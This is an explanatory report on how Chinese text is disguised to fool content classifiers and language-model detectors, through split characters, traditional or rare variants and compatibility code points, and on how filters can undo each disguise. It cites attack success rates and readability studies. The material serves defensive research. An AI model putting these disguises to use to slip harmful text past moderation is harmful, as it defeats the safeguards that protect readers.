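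口 and ロ can look almost identical, but they have different code points, U+53E3 and U+30ED. A program that undoes ordinary splits by looking for 力口 won't find カロ unless it first converts the Japanese letters into Chinese components. Doing this everywhere would corrupt some text, because カロ is also the start of カロリー, the Japanese word for "calorie". A sentence about food that quotes a Japanese label could end up with a stray 加.

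### Putting the parts back together

A filter could try to undo splitting before it classifies a text. In principle it only has to read the table backward and replace 米青 with 精. In practice, the table often allows several answers. The string 木又寸 has four:

| Grouping | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Join all three | 树 | "tree" |
| Join the first two | 权寸 | "power", "inch" |
| Join the last two | 木对 | "wood", "correct" |
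| Join nothing | 木又寸 | "wood", "again", "inch" |

When a program joins 木, 又 and 寸, the result depends on how it searches. If it starts from the left and joins the first pair it finds, it gets 权 and has 寸 left over. If it starts from the right, it gets 对, which it can join with 木 to make 树. It could also try the longest group first, which finds 树 at once if the table lists all three parts together.

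A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and the program can close each gap or leave it open, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible groupings. There are four for 木又寸 and 1,024 for the eleven-character version of the tree review. The table rules out most of the 1,024, because most neighboring characters don't combine to form another character.

The rest of the sentence can help with the choice. In 这棵木又寸很精美, "tree" fits the counting word 棵 much better than "power inch" does. A language model could compare the candidates by estimating how likely each version of the sentence is.

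Ordinary phrases are a harder problem, because their characters can form another character by coincidence. 女子 ("woman") looks like a split 好 ("good"), so a program that always joins such pairs would turn 女子篮球 ("women's basketball") into 好篮球 ("good basketball"). 门口 is the split form of 问, but it is also the usual word for "doorway", so the program would turn 他在门口 ("He is at the door") into 他在问 ("He is asking"). Both sentences are grammatical, so a grammar check wouldn't reveal the mistake. The program would also change names, such as 日立 (Hitachi), which would become 昱 ("bright").

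The opposite error is to leave a character split because its parts happen to make sense. 她 ("she") splits into 女也, which can also mean "women also". One sentence in *SinoGlyphBench* contains 看她会不会 ("see whether she will"), which becomes 看女也会不会 after splitting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 left 女也 as it was. In another case, the model was given an image containing 又寸, the split form of 对, and restored it as 又对. It replaced 寸 with 对 but kept the 又 that should have been merged into 对.

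A program could avoid some of the ambiguity by joining parts only into certain layouts. If it formed only left-right characters, 口贝 could become 呗 but not 员. But it would then miss 忘 written as 亡心, and 女子 would still be ambiguous because 好 is also a left-right character.

Joining characters can also disguise a message. Wang, Huang and colleagues use their splitting table in reverse to replace two neighboring characters with the one they would form. A reader who sees 好 where it makes no sense has to take it apart to get 女子. Only about one of the 121 disguised messages in their sample used this method. A program that undoes both disguises would have to try splitting characters as well as joining them.

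Huang, Shen and colleagues (*ReCAST*, 2026) trained a model on examples to restore disguised text, instead of using a fixed table. The researchers work for China Unicom, a telecommunications company, and wanted to detect fraud, gambling and pornography in text messages. They used a large language model to help produce 30,000 training examples, with disguises that included split characters, look-alikes, homophones and inserted symbols. They then trained a smaller model to mark the disguised passages, name the type of disguise and write out the restored message.

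On 200 disguised messages from real traffic, the smaller model marked exactly the right passages 92 percent of the time. Errors in its restored text amounted to 3.5 percent of the characters. These figures combine all the disguises, so the result for splitting alone could be better or worse.

Huang and colleagues also tested using one model to restore a message and a second to classify the result. This raised accuracy from 75.8 percent to 83.4 percent on 1,000 messages, but roughly doubled the average response time, from 0.67 to 1.42 seconds. A mistake in the first step can also cause an error in the second. If the restoring model wrongly changes 女子 to 好, for example, the classifier receives only the changed text.

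Their preferred system learns to restore text during training, but in use it classifies the original message directly. It reached 86.6 percent accuracy with an average response time of 0.71 seconds. It wrongly marked 2.8 percent of the harmless messages as harmful, the same share as the two-step version. Some of those messages contained typing errors and traditional characters, but none contained deliberate disguises.

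## What happens when simplified, traditional and variant forms are mixed?

A script swap changes how a word is written but not its meaning or pronunciation. 树 and 樹 both mean "tree" and are pronounced shù, so a reader who knows both forms doesn't have to decipher the swap. Some pairs look more alike than others. 黄 and 黃 ("yellow") differ by one stroke in the middle. 说 and 說 ("to say") differ mostly on the left, where simplification cut a component from seven strokes to two. 乐 and 樂 ("joy") hardly resemble each other, because 乐 comes from a cursive form of 樂 and has five strokes instead of fifteen.

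Simplified and traditional characters don't match one to one. Simplified 发 stands for both 發 ("to emit") and 髮 ("hair"). Simplified 后 stands for 後 ("behind"), but it is also the character for "queen" in both scripts. Sometimes one traditional character corresponds to two simplified ones. Taiwanese writers use 著 both in 著名 ("famous") and as the grammatical ending in 看著 ("looking"), while mainland writers use 著 in the first and 着 in the second. A program therefore can't always tell from a single character which script a text is in.

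### Four kinds of variant

| Kind | Example | Code points | Does Unicode normalization merge them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified and traditional | 乐 and 樂 ("joy") | U+4E50, U+6A02 | No |
| Regional | 兔 and 兎 ("rabbit") | U+5154, U+514E | No |
| Rare or archaic | 捷 and 㨗 ("quick") | U+6377, U+3A17 | No |
| Compatibility character | 不 ("not"), encoded twice | U+4E0D, U+F967 | Yes |

Traditional Chinese has regional variants. For "inside", Taiwan's standard form is 裡 and Hong Kong's is 裏, and both become 里 in simplified text. Japan simplified its characters separately, so "joy" has a third form, 楽, besides traditional 樂 and simplified 乐. Other regional differences exist only in the font, so they don't change the classifier's input. Mainland and Taiwanese fonts draw the small corner inside 骨 ("bone") on opposite sides, but both use the code point U+9AA8.

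Compatibility characters include the duplicates from the Korean standard (see the first section), such as the extra copies of 樂 listed in a tutorial from Aoyama Gakuin University.

The names of these categories aren't settled. According to Wikipedia's *Z-variant*, a 2002 draft internet standard called the two versions of 不 "font variants" and apparently used "Z-variant" only for pairs from different languages, such as the Chinese and Japanese characters for "rabbit".

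The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Han Database (Unihan)* (2024) describes the fields that Unicode uses to record such relationships. kSimplifiedVariant and kTraditionalVariant link simplified and traditional forms. kSemanticVariant links characters with the same meaning, and kSpecializedSemanticVariant links characters that share only some of their meanings. kZVariant links characters that differ only in shape. Another field lists spoofing variants, which look alike and could be substituted in bad faith.

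HexDocs' *Variants*, the manual of a software library that uses this data, explains a typical entry. The kSemanticVariant entry for 㨗 is "U+6377<kHanYu:TZ". U+6377 is 捷, and kHanYu refers to the *Hanyu Da Zidian*, a large historical dictionary. The letters TZ mean that the dictionary lists the two characters as identical in meaning and 捷 as the preferred form.

### What normalization merges

Unicode normalization gives equivalent texts the same code points. Canonical equivalence covers different encodings of the same character, such as Å stored as one code point or as A followed by a ring. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers pairs such as ④ and 4. Of the four normalization forms, NFC and NFD apply only canonical equivalence, while NFKC and NFKD apply both kinds.

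Despite their name, Chinese compatibility characters have canonical equivalents, so all four Unicode normalization forms replace U+F967 with U+4E0D. In the artificial tree review, the usual script swap doesn't work on 精 ("fine"), but the character has a compatibility version at U+FA1D. A filter that searches for 精美 ("exquisite") would miss text containing that version unless it normalized the text first.

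Lunde (2025) shows in *Unicode Version 17.0 CJK Unified Ideographs* that the compatibility block contains twelve ordinary characters. Normalization doesn't change them, but a program that rejected the whole block would reject them too. Some software also normalizes text in its own way. According to a comment in *ucs-normalize*, part of the GNU Emacs text editor, the version of normalization for Apple's HFS file system skips the Chinese compatibility characters.

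Normalization changes only some of the separate symbols for radicals. U+2F4A, which looks like 木 ("wood"), becomes 木 only under NFKC and NFKD. The standard defines no equivalent for U+2EA1, the second 氵 described in the previous section, so all four normalization forms leave it unchanged.

Normalization also does not merge 乐 with 樂, 兔 with 兎, 捷 with 㨗, or 清 with 淸. A standard procedure that merged 發 with 髮 would damage ordinary text. A developer who wants to undo script swaps needs a separate conversion step.

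### CWordAttacker

The script-swap attack that researchers usually cite is CWordAttacker, which Tong Xin and colleagues published in 2020. According to *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (Cao, Dawa and colleagues, 2024), it scores words by deletion, much as Argot does in the black-box setting, and then replaces words with their traditional forms or with pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters.

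The tree review shows why the attack needs pinyin as well. Its key word, 精美, has no separate traditional form, so the attack can only replace it with the pinyin *jingmei*. The characters that do change, 这 (這) and 树 (樹), contribute little to the praise.

Two later studies reran CWordAttacker to compare it with their own attacks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Character-level Adversarial Samples Generation Approach for Chinese Text Classification*, tested it on eleven classifiers and three datasets. The classifiers lost between 3 and 14 percentage points of accuracy, with average losses of 5.5 points on hotel reviews, 9.6 on microblog posts and 8.7 on product reviews. An older attack that replaces words with homophones caused similar average losses of 6.3, 8.9 and 10.3 points.

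In *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested stronger classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa. BERT is a Google language model that developers often adapt for classification, and RoBERTa is a later model of the same type. The table gives the attack success rates, with the perturbation rates in brackets.

| Texts | BERT | RoBERTa |
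|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | 32.7% (17.4%) | 30.4% (18.6%) |
| Hotel reviews | 36.2% (15.4%) | 32.7% (17.2%) |
| Spam text messages | 17.5% (19.3%) | 16.0% (19.6%) |
| News | 27.2% (19.0%) | 25.8% (19.7%) |

CWordAttacker had the lowest success rate of the four attacks in every row. On the two sets of reviews, the other three changed BERT's label between 59 and 66 percent of the time, with similar perturbation rates. The gap fits an objection from Wang and colleagues, who developed the Sound-Shape Code attack. They argue that attacks limited to one kind of substitution make too little use of the features of Chinese.

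Neither study reports results for traditional characters and pinyin separately. Pinyin may account for most of the successes, since it can replace any Chinese word with Latin letters. The figures therefore suggest that script swaps are a fairly weak attack, without showing how weak.

### Why the training text matters

Suppose a classifier is trained only on reviews in simplified Chinese. Its training data contains many examples of 树 ("tree") after the counting word 棵, but none of the traditional form 樹. If its vocabulary includes 樹, training has not adjusted that character's embedding, so the embedding carries no information about trees. A word-based model can lose more, because swapping one character produces a whole word that was not in the training data. It may have learned that 快乐 ("happy") is a strong sign of a positive review but have no entry for 快樂.

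A model trained on both scripts is better able to handle swaps between them. Its training text contains 一棵树 and 一棵樹 ("a tree") in similar sentences, so 树 and 樹 probably have similar embeddings, even if nothing labels them as forms of one character. This can help even if all the labeled reviews are simplified, because developers usually start from a model already trained on a large amount of unlabeled text. Google trained its standard Chinese BERT on both scripts, which may be one reason for CWordAttacker's modest results.

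Mixing the scripts within a word could still cause trouble for a model trained on both. Its training data will include both 发现 and 發現 ("to discover"), but probably few examples of 發现, which is half traditional and half simplified. A model that works character by character should handle this better than one that treats each word as a unit.

Large language models are usually trained on plenty of text in both scripts. When Yang and colleagues tested them on harmful text in 2025, traditional forms barely lowered the detection rate and sometimes raised it. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used script mixing as one of four ways to rewrite harmful text that was already indirect. On average, the four methods raised the miss rate of seven detectors only slightly, from 68.4 to 69.5 percent.

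### Converting everything to one script

People sometimes mix scripts for ordinary reasons, so a filter that treats mixing as a warning sign can flag harmless text. A mainland writer might copy a song title from a Taiwanese website or keep the traditional form of someone's name. Many people in Taiwan write the island's name as 台灣, with the simpler 台 in place of 臺. Yang and colleagues describe the two scripts as "rarely mixed", but even a rare habit produces many false alarms in a large volume of text. Suppose 1 percent of a million harmless messages mix scripts, and another 100 messages use a script swap as a disguise. A rule against mixing would flag about 10,000 harmless messages to catch those 100.

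Converting every text to one script avoids this problem because it doesn't treat the mixture as suspicious. For a classifier trained on simplified text, the procedure could be:

1. Normalize the text, which removes the compatibility characters.
2. Find phrases that need special treatment, starting with the longest, and convert each as a whole.
3. Convert the remaining characters one at a time.

Converting traditional characters to simplified ones turns 這棵樹很精美 back into 这棵树很精美. The classifier then receives the same text as it would have without the swap, so it must give the same answer.

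Step 2 is necessary because some traditional characters have more than one simplified form. 乾 becomes 干 in 乾燥 ("dry") but stays the same in 乾坤 ("heaven and earth"). 著 becomes 着 in 看著 but stays the same in 著名. A converter that converted each character separately would get one word in each pair wrong.

Converting simplified Chinese to traditional is harder than the reverse. The program has to choose 發 or 髮 for each 发, based on the word it appears in. Sometimes the word is also ambiguous, and only the rest of the sentence shows which form is right. For example, 下面 can mean "below", which stays 下面 in traditional Chinese, or "to boil noodles", which becomes 下麵.

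Converting to simplified Chinese avoids that choice but erases the distinction. This matters little if the classifier learned from mainland text, which doesn't make the distinction anyway. It matters more for text from Taiwan or Hong Kong, where the difference between 面 and 麵 could have helped the classifier. Conversion can also merge different surnames, such as 后 and 後, which both become 后. A filter can limit the damage by keeping the original text and using the converted copy only for classification.

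Rare variants are the main gap in this remedy. According to HexDocs, programs converting between simplified and traditional Chinese don't need to consult the two fields for semantic variants. That makes sense for ordinary conversion, but a filter that follows the advice could leave 㨗 unchanged and miss 楽, which is neither the simplified nor the traditional Chinese form. Coverage also depends on the version of the data. In a history of Unihan, Lunde explains that the fields and the number of characters in each have changed with every version of Unicode.

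A developer could add the other variant fields to the conversion table, but this would merge some characters that aren't interchangeable. Characters in the specialized field share a meaning only in certain uses. The semantic field also includes cases where sources disagree about how two characters are related. Following links from one character to the next causes more false matches. 發 links to 发, and 发 links to 髮, so a program that treated all linked characters as equivalent would merge 發 ("emit") with 髮 ("hair"). Adding only the variants that appear in real messages would be safer, but the table would always be somewhat out of date.

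Conversion can also fail when someone combines a script swap with character splitting. The traditional 樹 splits into 木尌, and 尌 has no simplified form. A filter that converted the text first would leave 木尌 unchanged, and a splitting table that covered only simplified characters wouldn't include the pair. The filter would have to join the parts into 樹 and then convert that to 树.

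## How readable is the altered text?

An altered text is useful to an attacker only if people can still understand it. Three teams have tested this on native Chinese speakers, and their results at first seem to conflict. Two people identified nearly every altered character, but four others rated sentences with split characters only 3.5 out of 5 on average.

| Study | Readers | What they read | Result |
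|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (Argot) | 25 volunteers | 50 altered texts, each beside its original | 84% readable, 91% same label, 4.6 out of 5 for meaning |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 annotators | Sentences with 27 to 29% of characters altered | Out of 5: look-alikes 3.7, splitting 3.5, traditional forms 4.5 |
| *SinoGlyphBench* | 2 undergraduates | 572 altered characters without context | 99.13% of answers correct |

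### With the original alongside

To test Argot, Zhang and colleagues picked 50 of its texts at random and recruited 25 volunteers aged around 24, about as many women as men. The volunteers said whether they could understand each text, chose a label for it, and scored from 0 to 5 how closely its meaning matched the original.

Volunteers saw each altered text beside its original. They needed both to score meaning, but seeing the original made the other two questions too easy. A volunteer who couldn't make out a word could find it in the original and could use the original to choose the label, while someone who receives a disguised message has only the altered version.

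Zhang and colleagues present the first two results as shares of the volunteers, but 91 percent of 25 people is not a whole number, so the figures are more likely to be shares of all the answers. In that case, at least 7 percent of the answers gave the original label to a text that the same volunteer couldn't understand. Those volunteers may have relied on the original text or on the words that Argot hadn't changed. Argot altered only 9 to 14 percent of the characters in reviews on average.

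The texts also mixed all five of Argot's kinds of change. In all the text Argot generated, similar-sound substitutions were the most common change, followed by look-alikes and reordering. The 84 percent figure is therefore little evidence of how readable split characters are. Even the result for look-alikes would be hard to isolate. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a review that begins 很很很不错 ("very, very, very good") becomes 狠狠狠不错. They count this as a look-alike substitution, but 很 ("very") and 狠 ("ruthless") are both pronounced hěn, so a reader can recover the word by sound.

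### Ratings of whole sentences

Yang and colleagues' program altered only the words that made a sentence harmful. Four annotators, two with a bachelor's degree in literature and two with a master's in engineering, rated each kind of change separately on a scale from 1 ("completely unreadable") to 5 ("fully readable and coherent").

Traditional forms received the highest rating of the eight kinds of change in the study. Pinyin written out in full came next with 4.4. Characters with the same sound received 4.2, and look-alikes received 3.7. Splitting tied for the lowest rating with pinyin initials, which reduce each syllable to its first letter.

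The researchers discarded sentences rated below 3, which would raise the average rating, though probably not by much. Eight kinds of change to the original 2,533 harmful sentences would produce 20,264 altered versions. The finished collection contains 20,087, so if the researchers made each version once, they discarded at most 177, or less than 1 percent. Even if all 177 were split sentences with the lowest possible rating, including them would lower the average for splitting only from 3.5 to 3.3.

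The annotators' familiarity with the material could matter more. The same four people also checked whether a language model had marked the right words in the original sentences, so they may have remembered what an altered sentence was supposed to mean when they rated it.

### One character at a time

The two undergraduates who worked on *SinoGlyphBench* each looked at 572 altered forms, without any surrounding sentence, and named the character behind each one. They scored 99.13 percent, which means ten mistakes in 1,144 answers. No form was missed by both readers, so the mistakes were on ten different forms.

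Nearly all of the forms were split characters. Readers scored 100 percent on cross-script forms and 99.08 percent on split ones, so all ten mistakes were on split forms. An error rate of 0.92 percent means that the ten mistakes came from about 1,087 answers. Allowing for rounding, between 541 and 546 of the forms were split and only 26 to 31 were cross-script. The perfect cross-script score therefore comes from at most 62 answers. If readers had misread cross-script forms as often as split ones, they would still have had a better than even chance of making no mistakes on them.

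The benchmark's compilers had hand-picked forms they could still recognize, so the 99 percent mainly shows that two other people agreed with them. A program that splits every character in a decomposition table would produce many forms the compilers would have rejected. The task was also easier than reading a sentence, because the readers knew that each form stood for one character. In running text, a reader first has to notice that 米 and 青 are parts of one character.

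In a second test, two undergraduates compared 200 pairs of split and cross-script versions. For each pair, they could choose either version, call it a tie or reject both. A version won if at least one reader chose it and neither chose the other version. Cross-script versions won 148 times and split versions 20 times, with 32 pairs undecided. The readers agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.414, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

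The result shows a clear preference, but people could prefer カロ to 力口 because it looks neater, even if they read both equally well. The benchmark isn't based on the assumption that cross-script forms are generally easier for people to read.

They also report that two annotators sorted all 980 unaltered source texts into four categories with a kappa of 0.333 before discussing their differences. People who can read a text may still disagree about its label, which is another reason for caution with label tests like the one for Argot.

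### Understanding a text and reading it comfortably

A sentence can contain several altered characters, but the added chance of a mistake explains little of the gap between 99 percent and 3.5 out of 5. At a perturbation rate of 27 percent, a 20-character sentence has about five altered characters. If readers recognized each 99.08 percent of the time, they would get all five right in about 95 percent of sentences.

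Which characters were altered probably matters more. Yang and colleagues' program had to alter whichever words made a sentence harmful, even if their characters split badly, while SinoGlyphBench could leave such characters out. The two studies also used different questions. An annotator can understand every word of a sentence and still give it a 3 because it took effort to read.

*Using singular value decomposition to investigate degraded Chinese character recognition* (Wang, Schotter and colleagues, 2013) shows how far understanding and effort can diverge. Sixteen native speakers in Boston read 14-character sentences while a camera tracked their eyes, and answered a true-or-false question after each one. In three of the four versions of the text, about 30 percent of every character was missing.

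| Missing part of each character | Reading time per sentence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 seconds | 90% |
| Least important lines | 4.29 seconds | 89% |
| Random lines | 5.73 seconds | 85% |
| Most important lines | 9.90 seconds | 80% |

When the characters' most important strokes were missing, reading took two and a half times as long, but readers still answered four out of five questions correctly. Recording only their answers would have missed most of the difficulty.

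### The parts that readers need most

To decide which lines were important, the researchers treated the picture of each character as a grid A of 40 by 40 numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel. Singular value decomposition writes such a grid as a sum of simpler patterns:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern combines a column of numbers, u, with a row of numbers, vᵀ. The weights, σ, go from largest to smallest, so the first patterns capture most of the character's shape and later ones add detail. The researchers rebuilt each character from some of these patterns. They kept a line in full if at least 35 percent of it reappeared, and otherwise deleted it.

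The most important lines were on the left side of the character, where writers usually begin. The calculation doesn't include stroke order, so the importance of these lines comes only from their shape.

Earlier experiments had similar results. In *Using stroke removal to investigate Chinese character identification during reading*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2012) removed 15, 30 or 50 percent of the strokes. Text with 15 percent missing was as easy to read as normal text. With 30 or 50 percent missing, reading was easiest if the characters kept their overall shape, harder if they lost their last strokes and hardest if they lost their first ones. Yu, Xiong and colleagues review older studies in which removing the left or upper part of a character did more harm than removing the right or lower part.

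These results suggest that some look-alikes are easier to read than others. Readers should recognize 树 ("tree") more easily from 村 ("village") than from 对 ("correct"), which lacks the left side of 树, but none of these studies compared the two.

Context can keep a sentence readable even when a character loses many of its strokes. Yang and colleagues give the example 也塘里的水很清 ("The water in the pond is very clear"), in which 也 ("also") replaces 池 ("pond"). This removes the left side of 池, which is half of its strokes. They consider the sentence readable, but much of that is due to the other words. The next character, 塘, also means "pond", and 水 ("water") comes soon after.

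Many look-alikes, such as 睛 ("eye") and 精 ("fine"), differ on the left, the side that matters most in these experiments. But deleting a component leaves a gap, while replacing it produces another real character, so results for one don't necessarily apply to the other.

### One wrong character in an ordinary sentence

In *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whole-character replacements directly. They tracked the eyes of 32 students in Tianjin, aged 18 to 26, who didn't know that some sentences contained errors. In one sentence, a woman chooses a necklace (项链) for her mother's birthday. Some students saw the correct word. Others saw 项 (xiàng) with a stroke missing, or saw it replaced by its look-alike 顶 (dǐng, "top") or its homophone 像 (xiàng, "to resemble").

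| First character of the word | First look | Total time on the word | Time on the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 236 ms | 336 ms | 2,581 ms |
| Missing a stroke | 254 ms | 415 ms | 2,679 ms |
| Look-alike | 257 ms | 553 ms | 2,914 ms |
| Homophone | 274 ms | 603 ms | 3,021 ms |

Each student read 64 such sentences, 16 of each kind, mixed with 64 others. They answered 98 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, so the errors rarely kept them from understanding the text. But a single look-alike added 217 milliseconds to the time they spent on the word and made the whole sentence about 13 percent slower to read.

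The look-alike and the missing stroke delayed readers about equally at first, but the look-alike was more disruptive when readers went back to the word. A plausible explanation is that readers mistake 顶 for 项 at a glance, then find that its sound and meaning don't fit the sentence. A shape with a missing stroke has no sound or meaning of its own. Attackers can rarely use this error, the mildest of the three, because the shape is usually impossible to type.

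Similar characters can also interfere with each other outside a sentence. *Some neighbors are more interfering* describes four experiments in which a character appeared for 33 to 67 milliseconds before another that differed by one or two strokes. The first character slowed recognition of the second by about 11 milliseconds on average. Other researchers got a different result with a similar method, and it is unclear why. An 11-millisecond delay is tiny compared with the one a look-alike causes in a sentence.

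Homophones disrupted reading the most in the eye-tracking experiment, but Yang and colleagues' annotators found them easier than look-alikes. The students in the experiment expected normal text and had no reason to sound out a strange word, while an annotator who knows that a sentence contains a disguised word can try saying it aloud. The experiment also used only homophones that looked nothing like the original character and look-alikes that sounded nothing like it. An attacker who writes 睛 for 精 keeps the sound and most of the shape, which should be easier to read than either kind of error in the experiment.

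The sentences averaged 20 characters, so one wrong character is a perturbation rate of about 5 percent. Yang and colleagues altered more than five times that share of characters. Their sentences could slow readers by well over 13 percent, although readers who recognize the disguise might adapt to it.

The target words were also hard to guess. Ten other people who saw only the beginning of each sentence guessed the right word about 2 percent of the time. The word is easier to guess in the review of the artificial tree, because the counting word 棵 comes before 村.

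### Components spread out or moved

Splitting a character keeps its components but changes the distance between them and sometimes their position. *Non-monotonic developmental trend of holistic processing in visual expertise* cites evidence that the spacing between components affects how people recognize a character, even though moving them apart doesn't turn it into a different one.

A component's position also affects how easily people recognize a character. *Taking a Radical Position* describes an experiment by Ding and colleagues, who showed people one character before another and asked whether the second was real. People recognized the second character more easily if both had a component in the same position, but not if the shared component was in a different position. This supports Argot's rule against splitting top-bottom characters, such as 忘 ("to forget").

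The rule still leaves many characters to split. According to *The Inversion Effect for Chinese Characters is Modulated by Radical Organization*, about 63 percent of more than 6,700 everyday characters have a left-right layout and 23 percent have a top-bottom one. Some left-right characters contain parts that can't stand alone, so the share with a readable split is lower.

Reading experience could make split characters harder to recognize. The same paper describes evidence that skilled readers bind components into a single unit and tend to see the largest familiar unit available. That unit is the whole character in 精, but splitting it into 米青 leaves 米 ("rice") and 青 ("green") as the largest units, so a practiced reader may see two words before noticing that they form 精.

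Other evidence suggests that readers also have practice with the parts of characters. In a Stroop test, people name the color of a character's ink and try to ignore what the character means. *Lexical processing of Chinese sub-character components* reports four experiments in which a color word inside a character, such as 青 in 猜 ("to guess"), interfered with this task even if the character had nothing to do with color. People therefore process a character's components even when they don't need to, which may help them rebuild a character from its parts.

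None of these experiments used split characters in running text, so the rating of 3.5 from Yang and colleagues is still the most direct evidence of how readable such text is.

### Readers who have only the altered version

The high rating for traditional forms depends on whether readers know both scripts. Someone who knows only 乐 ("joy") may not recognize 樂. Context could help, but the average of 4.5 doesn't show how well such a reader would understand the text.

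Eye-tracking research allows comparisons between the two scripts, but these don't measure how much harder a single traditional character, such as 樹, makes an otherwise simplified sentence to read. *Stroke Encoding Processes of Chinese Character During Sentence Reading* compared 32 readers of traditional Chinese with 34 readers of simplified Chinese, and found that changes in visual complexity affected the simplified group more. In *The Beijing Sentence Corpus II*, Yan, Pan and Kliegl (2025) recorded eye movements for traditional versions of sentences that an earlier collection had presented in simplified characters.

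The three studies of adversarial text also don't report reading times, and none shows how accurately people would understand an altered message they weren't expecting.

The necklace experiment by Zhang and colleagues offers a suitable design. Each student saw only one version of a sentence, so nobody could use the original as a guide. Researchers could test look-alikes, splits and script swaps the same way, timing the readers and asking them to write down what each sentence meant. Unaltered sentences would provide the baseline that the Argot study lacks. The choice of readers would also matter. The Argot volunteers and the participants in the Boston and Tianjin experiments were all young adults. Older people, or those who spend less time online, may have less practice with split characters.

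## What does an embedding model do with a swapped, rare or split character?

A reader can get from 睛美 to 精美 ("exquisite") because 睛 ("eye") looks like 精 ("fine"). A language model starts from numbers instead. Its tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. The Digital Orientalist's *To Merge or Not to Merge* (2025) explains that people read these tokens as characters or words, but they function as numbers inside the model. Each token's number identifies a row in a large table, and that row holds the token's embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT.

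As with word2vec, a character's row depends on the sentences in which it appears, not on its shape. The row for 精 reflects words such as 精美, 精神 ("spirit") and 酒精 ("alcohol"), while the row for 睛 comes almost entirely from 眼睛 ("eye"). Both characters have 青 on the right, but this does not make their rows similar. *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (2026) reports that mainstream Chinese models still treat characters this way.

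Researchers usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, one for how often a character appears in praise and one for how often it appears near words for the body. 精 might be (4, 1), 美 ("beautiful") might be (5, 0) and 睛 might be (0, 3). The similarity of 精 and 美 would be 0.97, and that of 精 and 睛 would be 0.24. The individual numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear meanings, but the comparison works the same way.

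Some characters that share a component have similar embeddings. For example, 河 ("river") and 湖 ("lake") both contain 氵, the water component. Their embeddings are similar because people write about rivers and lakes in similar sentences, and they would be just as similar if the characters looked nothing alike.

After the lookup, BERT and later models use further layers to combine each token's embedding with those of the tokens around it. BERT learns by predicting hidden characters from the rest of the sentence, so its training relies heavily on context. In 这棵树很睛美, the surrounding characters can shift the numbers for 睛 toward a meaning that fits a description of a tree. Starting from the wrong row still makes this harder, because the embedding for 睛 is strong evidence that the sentence is about eyes.

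### When the unit is a word

A word-based model has a single row for 精美. Changing 精 to 睛 produces 睛美, which isn't in any dictionary. The segmenter may split this into 睛 and 美, so that the model still receives 美 ("beautiful"). It may instead treat 睛美 as one new word. The model has no row for that word, so it substitutes the unknown token and loses 美 as well as the altered character.

Splitting can also create words that the writer never used. 小精灵 ("little elf") becomes 小米青灵, and a segmenter that takes the longest string in its dictionary will start with 小米 ("millet"), so the model receives a word for millet and none for elf. Liu and colleagues suspect that these broken words are why word-based classifiers are generally easier to fool than character-based ones.

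### A fixed list of characters

Chinese BERT treats each Chinese character as a separate token, so 睛 can't change the token for 美. But its vocabulary is fixed, at 21,128 tokens according to Hugging Face's *Bert-base-chinese* page and 22,675 according to *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The lower figure is probably the one to use, because it comes from the released model's settings.

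The vocabulary's 21,128 tokens include letters, digits and punctuation as well as Chinese characters, so they cover less than 22 percent of the 97,680 characters in Unicode's unified set. That is still plenty for the 3,500 characters in common use, so 精, 睛, 米 ("rice") and 青 ("green") should all have their own rows. Common traditional forms such as 樹 should too, since Google trained the model on both simplified and traditional text. Gaps are more likely among components that people rarely type alone, such as 彳 and 辶, and among archaic variants such as 㨗, the old form of 捷 ("quick").

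A character that isn't in the tokenizer's vocabulary gets the ID of the unknown token, as in the BERT tokenizer of LiBai, an open-source library for training language models. The tokenizer can usually split a missing English word into several pieces, but a Chinese character is already a single symbol, so the tokenizer can't split it further.

All missing characters therefore share one embedding. If 㨗 and 鬰 ("lush") are both missing, the model receives the same 768 numbers for each, although the characters look different and mean different things. 精 and 睛 look alike but have separate embeddings. Replacing a character with a rare variant to hide a word has nearly the same effect on the model as deleting the character, but a reader who recognizes the variant still gets the meaning.

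### Breaking characters into bytes

Many large language models avoid the unknown token by starting from bytes. UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode text, represents most Chinese characters with three bytes. There are only 256 possible bytes, so a vocabulary that includes all of them can represent any character, however rare.

Three tokens for every character would make Chinese text very long, so developers add longer tokens by a method called byte-pair encoding:

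1. Count how often each pair of neighboring tokens appears in a large collection of text.
2. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token.
3. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

A tokenizer merges the bytes of a common character early, into one token, but may leave a rare character in two or three fragments. *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025) counted the tokens for 4,895 characters in GPT-4, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and GPT-4o about 200,000. Llama 3 appears to have started with GPT-4's vocabulary and added common Chinese characters.

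| Character | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 茶 ("tea") | 2 tokens | 1 token | 1 token |
| 吗 (question particle) | 2 tokens | 1 token | 1 token |
| 茎 ("stem") | 2 tokens | 2 tokens | 2 tokens |
| 骆 ("camel") | 3 tokens | 2 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Share of the 4,895 characters with more than one token | 89% | 57% | 64% |

The number of fragments depends on the model as well as the character. Haslett notes that Qwen, a Chinese model, very rarely breaks up characters.

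The bytes also set limits on the token count of an altered character. Here are four forms of 精, with the bytes written in base 16:

| Form | Bytes | Most tokens possible |
|---|---|---|
| 精 (U+7CBE) | E7 B2 BE | 3 |
| Look-alike 睛 | E7 9D 9B | 3 |
| Compatibility copy of 精 (U+FA1D) | EF A8 9D | 3 |
| Split form 米青 | E7 B1 B3, E9 9D 92 | 6 |

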